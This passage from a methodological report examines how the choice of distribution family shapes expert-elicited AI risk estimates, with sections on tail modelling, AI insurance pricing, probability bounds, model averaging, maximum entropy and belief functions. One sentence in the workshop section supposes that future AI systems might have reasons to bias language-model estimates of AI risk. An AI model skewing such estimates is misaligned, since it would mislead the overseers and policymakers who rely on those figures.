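$$P(Y>y)=P\left(c>c^*+Cy^{1/k}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The tail of the loss then depends on the tail of $c$. If $c$ has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, the loss has one with index $\alpha/k$. If $c$ has an exponential tail and $k=1$, the loss has an exponential tail too, and if $c$ has a maximum, so does the loss. The modeller has only moved the choice of family from the loss to $c$.

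If the loss is instead largest just past the threshold, as $(c-c^*)^{-k}$, its tail is a power law with index $1/k$ for any family that gives $c$ a continuous, positive density at $c^*$. The same arithmetic produced the long waits for an intelligence explosion. But barely crossing the threshold would have to do more damage than crossing it by a wide margin, which is hard to justify for AI. Perrier suggests several things $c$ could measure, including computing power and the intensity of attacks, but doesn't settle on one or fit the model to any losses.

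### Pricing AI losses

Insurers have to price rare losses even when they have few records of them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed accounts of imagined AI catastrophes and underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. A US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific attack that has never happened. The aim is to avoid treating the worst event on record as the worst one possible.

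Their mathematical model adds up losses $Z_i$ from a random number of catastrophes $N(t)$:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i.$$

It requires only that the distribution of $Z$ have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which is the average of $e^{sZ}$ as a function of $s$. In its usual sense, the second condition rules out every heavy-tailed family, including the lognormal, because for those families the average is infinite at every positive $s$. Underwriters might give Carpenter and colleagues a useful cost for each imagined event, but how far the tail extends would still depend on which events were listed.

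*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per use of AI seem to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident seem to be rising. It warns, without estimating the tail, that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers do little to control extreme risks. Insurers would then need much more capital, and selling more policies might no longer spread the risk, because one loss could exceed all the others combined.

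*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) anchors the upper tail to an actual loss, the more than \$460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost when its automated system sent out erroneous orders. But a single loss can't determine how heavy a tail is. Suppose the tail is a power law that starts at \$1 million. If one in 100 losses in the tail exceeds \$460 million, the index is 0.75 and the average loss is infinite. If only one in 10,000 does, the index is 1.5 and the average is \$3 million (calculated here). The paper recommends policy limits and public backstops for heavy-tailed uses, which doesn't require knowing which index is right.

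*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms adopting AI and uses a multiplier of 12 to amplify losses above a catastrophe threshold. Its sensitivity analysis varies several other settings by about 10% in each direction but keeps this multiplier fixed. The multiplier also enters the premium and raises the charge for severe losses by a factor of $1+12\times0.13=2.56$. Doubling the multiplier would raise that factor to 4.12 (calculated here), so the stability of the results under the other changes is little evidence of how they depend on the tail.

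Older kinds of insurance have enough claims to estimate a tail, though not always precisely. Insurers often model ordinary and large claims separately (*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, 2025), as Perrier suggests for AI. For one set of marine liability claims, the estimates of $\xi$ run from 0.8 to 1.1. At 0.8, the average claim is finite and a claim in the tail has a 0.3% chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold. At 1.1, the average is infinite and the chance is 1.5% (both percentages calculated here). None of the AI proposals has this much data for estimating its tail.

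### What the 2026 workshop left open

The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not settle who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. Skilled general forecasters might partly replace them, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of an attack. Experts simulated by language models are cheap and give coherent answers, but researchers haven't shown that the answers are accurate. Asking language models to estimate the risks of language models is also circular, which is more of a problem if future systems have reasons to bias the result.

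Dependence between inputs is another open problem. Most current models assume that inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. But estimating every correlation could add more uncertainty than it removes. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45.

Workshop participants also said that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Lower bounds can still help people decide which defences to build first, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which calls for an upper bound.

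The report's research priorities include simulated experts, ways to combine several models, and ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, but not the choice of distribution family or the modelling of tails. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against controlled trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI. Such trials could correct the estimated probability that an attack succeeds, but they wouldn't show how much damage the worst attacks would do.

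## How can an analyst keep a conclusion from resting on the family?

Asking the expert for more answers is the easiest way to protect against a badly chosen family, and refitting the model with other families is the next easiest. Both methods still rely on a handful of curves that the analyst chose. Probability bounds cover every curve consistent with the expert's answers, but the resulting ranges are often too wide to settle a decision.

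### Two more questions for the expert

Besides the interval, the most useful thing to ask an expert for is the median. If the interval is 2 to 50 years, a median near 10 practically rules out the normal distribution, and a median near 26 rules out the lognormal. Asking for the 99th percentile as well helps distinguish families that share a median. The last column of the table is explained below, and all figures were calculated for this report.

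| Family | Median (years) | 99th percentile (years) | Further wait if 50 years have passed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 | 60 | 5 |
| Uniform | 26 | 52 | 1 |
| Gamma | 14.6 | 73 | 10 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 97 | 18 |
| Log-uniform | 10 | 58 | 5 |

Neither question is enough alone. The lognormal and log-uniform have the same median, while the log-uniform and normal have almost the same 99th percentile.

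Experts are likely to answer the second question badly. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) cites evidence that people's 98% ranges miss the truth 20% to 45% of the time. The top of a 98% range is the 99th percentile, so if the misses fall equally on both sides, a stated 99th percentile is really between the 78th and the 90th. The question also requires experts to make fine distinctions. An answer of 60 years fits the normal, but 60 is also the 96.6th percentile of the lognormal (both calculated here). An expert with lognormal beliefs who can't tell 97% from 99% would therefore look like one with normal beliefs.

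Gosling mentions methods that use hypothetical data to learn about an expert's tails. For a waiting time, the analyst could ask the earlier hazard-rate question in a form that gives a number. The expert would imagine that 50 years have passed without the milestone, then name a further wait that is as likely to be too short as too long. The table's last column gives the answer each family implies. The question asks the expert for a median, which people judge better than an extreme percentile. But an expert who imagines having been wrong for 50 years may abandon the beliefs behind the original interval.

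With more answers from an expert, an analyst can also see when a curve fits poorly. The European Food Safety Authority elicited the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the share of citrus fruit infested by a moth, and Perepolkin and colleagues show that the fitted beta curve matches them only approximately.

Tail questions take up experts' time. SaferAI's cybercrime experts each made 50 estimates, so asking a tail question about every estimate would have added 50 questions per expert. It makes sense to ask them only about the inputs that affect the result.

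### Refitting the inputs that matter

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe a way to find those inputs, which they call pinching. The analyst treats one input as known exactly, reruns the model, and records how much narrower the result becomes. Suppose a model multiplies three independent lognormal factors with 90% intervals of 1 to 100, 2 to 50 and 5 to 10. Fixing the first factor at its median narrows the product's 90% interval by 42% on a logarithmic scale. Fixing the second narrows it by 18%, and fixing the third by less than 1% (all calculated here), so the analyst can leave the third factor's family as it is.

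To pinch an input, the analyst has to choose a value at which to fix it and a measure of the result's width. Variance is the usual measure, but Ferson and Tucker argue that it may not be the best. The range or the distance between quartiles could rank the inputs differently. Pinching can also miss an input whose distribution family shifts the centre of the result more than it changes the spread.

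A more direct test is to change the family of one input at a time. With three families per input, a model with 33 inputs needs 67 runs, while trying every combination would take about 5.6 million billion (both calculated here). But changing one input at a time doesn't show how the effects compound. If three factors each have an interval of 1 to 100, changing one from lognormal to normal multiplies the expected product by 1.9, and changing all three multiplies it by 6.8. The analyst should also run the model with every influential input switched together.

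The three families should differ in both centre and tail. For the 2-to-50-year wait, the chance of arrival within ten years is 50% with a lognormal, 35% with a gamma and 14% with a normal, so the report should give a range of 14% to 50%. A gamma and a Weibull give 35% and 32% (both calculated here), but the two curves are so alike that their agreement is little evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the family. If the expert has also given a median, every family in the test should match it. Even then, the tails can differ. The metalog and Myerson curves that matched 2, 10 and 50 years gave chances from 0.17% to 1.7% for a wait of more than a century.

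Refitting takes almost no effort once the model exists, but a fourth family could give an estimate outside the resulting range.

### Probability bounds

To get true limits, the analyst can stop choosing curves and work with all of them. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of cumulative curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the expert's answers:

$$\underline F(x)\le F(x)\le \overline F(x).$$

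$F(x)$ is the unknown probability that the value is $x$ or less. If the 5th percentile is 2 years and the 95th is 50, then $F$ must be between 5% and 95% from 2 to 50 years, and at least 95% beyond that. The chance of exceeding a threshold is therefore between 5% and 95% for any threshold inside the interval, and between 0 and 5% for any threshold above 50 years.

The table shows how these limits change as the expert says more or less (all calculated here).

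| What the expert has stated | Arrival within 5 years | Wait beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% between 2 and 50, no split of the rest | 0–100% | 0–10% |
| 5th percentile 2, 95th percentile 50 | 5–95% | 0–5% |
| The same, with a median of 10 | 5–50% | 0–5% |
| The same, with a median of 10 and a 99th percentile of 97 | 5–50% | 0–1% |
| 5th percentile 2, 95th percentile 50, hazard rate never falls | 12–21% | 0–0.23% |

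The last row uses the hazard rate instead of another percentile. If the expert is confident that the hazard rate never falls, an exponential curve limits the possible distributions, as Ferson and colleagues explain, and both ranges here become much narrower. This condition also excludes the lognormal, whose hazard rate eventually falls. An analyst learns more by getting an expert to commit on this point than by eliciting any single percentile.

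The mean has no upper limit unless the quantity has a maximum. If the wait can't exceed 100 years, the mean is between 4.3 and 50.1 years, and if the maximum is 1,000 years, the upper limit on the mean is 95.1 years (calculated here). Data don't necessarily remove this dependence, since in an example from Ferson and colleagues with 15 measurements, the upper limit on the mean still rises linearly with the assumed maximum.

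To bound a product of uncertain factors, the analyst divides each factor's probability into slices and notes the range of values each slice could cover. For a factor with a 90% interval of 1 to 100, the simplest slices are 5% from 0 to 1, 90% from 1 to 100, and 5% above 100. The computer then takes every combination of one slice per factor. It multiplies the lower ends together and the upper ends together to get a range for the product, and, if the factors are independent, multiplies the slices' probabilities to get the probability of the combination. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations whose whole range exceeds a threshold gives a lower limit on the probability that the product exceeds it. Adding the probabilities of those where only the upper end exceeds it gives the upper limit.

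With three such factors, the limits on the chance that the product exceeds ten million are as follows (all calculated here).

| Largest possible value of each factor | Independent factors | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–14% | 0–15% |
| 1,000 | 0–0.7% | 0–7.5% |

With lognormal fits, this chance is 0.007%. If there is no maximum, one factor in its top slice can make the product exceed any threshold, so dependence barely matters. With a maximum of 1,000, at least two factors must be in their top slices at once for the product to exceed the threshold. The upper limit then becomes about eleven times as high if the analyst can't rule out dependence.

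Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, applies probability bound analysis to a decision about how many imported animals to test for a disease. Two inputs have bounds instead of distributions. The infection rate has a known minimum, median and maximum, and the cost of an outbreak has a known minimum, mean and maximum. When every input is given a single distribution and all are independent, the median expected loss is 1.43 million. With bounds, the median could be from 0.31 to 2.91 million, and the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 48%.

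Iskandar is mainly concerned with dependence and warns against treating independence as a harmless default. But across eleven sets of assumptions about dependence, the upper limit on that chance varied only between 46% and 53%. In this example, most of the width comes from not choosing distributions for the infection rate and the outbreak cost.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs with five slices each produce about 95 trillion combinations, and the computer must find the model's lowest and highest output for each one. Iskandar suggests evaluating only a sample of the combinations, or replacing a slow model with a fast approximation. For a large timelines model, an analyst could probably manage bounds on only the three or four most influential inputs.

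### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics complain that bounds are too wide to guide decisions. Ferson and colleagues answer that the width doesn't matter if the bounds are as tight as the evidence permits, and that a narrower answer would depend on wishful thinking. This is a good defence of how the bounds are calculated, but it doesn't help someone who has to make a decision when the bounds are wide.

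Whether the width of the bounds matters depends on the decision. Suppose 2 to 50 is an interval for damage in millions of dollars, and a firm would lose a further \$100 million if damage exceeded \$100 million. The expected extra loss is then between zero and \$5 million. A safeguard that costs \$6 million isn't worth buying, whichever family the analyst chooses. If the safeguard costs \$2 million, the decision depends on the family. A lognormal fit gives an expected extra loss of about \$0.9 million (calculated here), so under that fit the safeguard isn't worth buying.

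Iskandar lists several rules for such cases. Under interval dominance, an analyst prefers one option only if its worst expected result is better than the other's best, which leaves the choice about the \$2 million safeguard undecided. Under a maximin rule, the analyst picks the option with the best worst case and so buys the safeguard. Using this rule in effect assumes the heaviest tail that the expert's answers permit, and that choice also needs defending. *Probability bound analysis* (2020), a paper on medical decision models, leaves analysts to judge when bounds are preferable to a chosen distribution.

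### Averaging over families

An analyst who needs a single probability can average the probabilities from different families. With equal weights on the normal and lognormal fits to 2 to 50 years, the chance of a wait beyond a century is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the lognormal. Adding the uniform and log-uniform with equal weights would halve it to about 0.2% (calculated here), although neither adds information about long waits. An averaged tail probability is therefore roughly the heaviest-tailed family's probability multiplied by its weight.

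Ordinary Bayesian model averaging shifts weight toward the models that best predicted the data. An expert's interval gives no reason to prefer one common family over another, so the weights stay as the analyst first set them.

Ferson and colleagues object that averaging mixes incompatible theories and can produce a distribution that no theory supports. The average of the normal and lognormal has a median of 17.6 years (calculated here), which an expert who believed either curve would reject. They prefer to report the envelope, which gives a probability of 0.00002% to 0.9% for a wait longer than a century. Like Ferson's case against uniform inputs, this objection is strongest for frequencies. For degrees of belief about one event, averaging is the correct way to express doubt between two curves if the weights reflect what someone believes. Asking the expert for a median is still better than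 averaging over two possible medians.

### Maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy fitting is supposed to remove the choice of family. From all the distributions that satisfy the stated constraints, the analyst picks the one with the largest entropy,

$$H=-\int f(x)\ln f(x)\,dx,$$

a measure of how spread out the density $f$ is. If the only constraints are a minimum and a maximum, the result is a uniform distribution. If they are a mean and a variance, it is a normal.

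With the 5th and 95th percentiles as constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 2 and 50 years, much like Cooke's construction. The analyst must also set a maximum for the upper 5%, because without one the entropy keeps rising as that 5% is spread further out. The chance of a wait beyond a century is 3.3% if the maximum is 200 years and 4.7% if it is 1,000 years (calculated here). Both are several times the lognormal's figure, so a method meant to assume as little as possible produces a very heavy tail.

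As with Cooke's construction, the result depends on the scale. Maximising entropy over years gives a median of 26, the same as the normal, while maximising it over the logarithm of years gives 10, the same as the lognormal (calculated here). The method assumes that the constraints include everything the expert knows, that the limits are right, and that the analyst has picked the right scale.

### Belief and plausibility

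Some researchers would give up single probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, not randomness, and that one number can't express both. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, because only two are known to be blank, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the three faces seen.

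Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Then

$$\text{belief}=C,\qquad \text{plausibility}=1-N=C+I,\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}.$$

An expert with $C=0.25$ and $N=0.75$ has no ignorance, and gives a catastrophe a probability and a plausibility of 25%. An expert with $C=0.001$ and $N=0.003$ gives it the same probability but a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker who heard only the probabilities would miss how differently the two experts see the evidence.

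Probability bounds are closely related to measures of belief and plausibility. If an expert's 90% interval is 2 to 50 years, the belief that the wait will exceed a century is 0 and the plausibility is 5%, which are the limits calculated above.

When analysts combine experts, the result depends on how they treat each expert's remaining confidence and which rule they use. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what remains. Under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, the combined belief is 3% and the plausibility is 32%. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence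 is independent, which is doubtful if they have read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming. An analyst who avoids choosing a family must still choose a rule, and that choice can matter just as much.

A Bayesian would reply that probability can already represent ignorance. If every share of starred faces was equally likely beforehand, seeing one star in three makes each hidden face 40% likely to have a star, so the chance of rolling one is 37%. Turning over a fourth face would raise that chance to 50% if it had a star and lower it to 28% if it were blank (all calculated here). The size of these changes shows how much the person doesn't know, and they can still use the 37% to decide on a bet. The reply is less convincing when the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. For the expert with $C=0.001$ and $N=0.003$, Lohn's formula gives 25%,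 while splitting the ignorance evenly gives 49.9% (calculated here), and there is hardly any evidence to choose between them.

Ferson and colleagues cite the statistician Peter Walley, who interprets the lower figure as the most someone would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. Under this interpretation, someone can rationally refuse to buy the bet at 30 cents and also refuse to sell it at 40. But a government can't refuse to have a policy, so at some point it needs a probability or a decision rule that can take its place. Lohn asks policymakers to supplement probabilities with two questions, how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. That seems worth doing, though the answers wouldn't show when a catastrophe might come or how much damage it might do.

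### What a published model should disclose

Readers can repeat these checks only if a model's authors publish each input's interval, the percentage it covers, and how they split the remaining probability between the two sides. "Lognormal, 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months" is enough to refit the input with a gamma. A median alone or a plot of the final result is not enough. The exact wording of the question also matters, because "lowest plausible value" and "5th percentile" justify different fits.

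Analysts should also name the distribution family and say why they chose it. Perepolkin and colleagues say that mathematical convenience and the functions available in the software often influence the choice. If either was the reason, readers should know, because it gives them no grounds to prefer the curve. Analysts should also report any limits the fitting procedure added and how the program handled impossible draws, such as negative waiting times. They could publish values implied by each fitted curve, including its median and 99th percentile, and state whether the experts accepted them.

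If several experts contributed, readers need each person's answers, with names removed if necessary, and the method used to combine the answers. Otherwise they can't tell whether a long tail came from one pessimist or from the distribution family. The code should let readers change families and correlations without rewriting the model. An analyst who adjusts the simulated distribution by hand should publish both the original and the adjusted version, as Lifland did.
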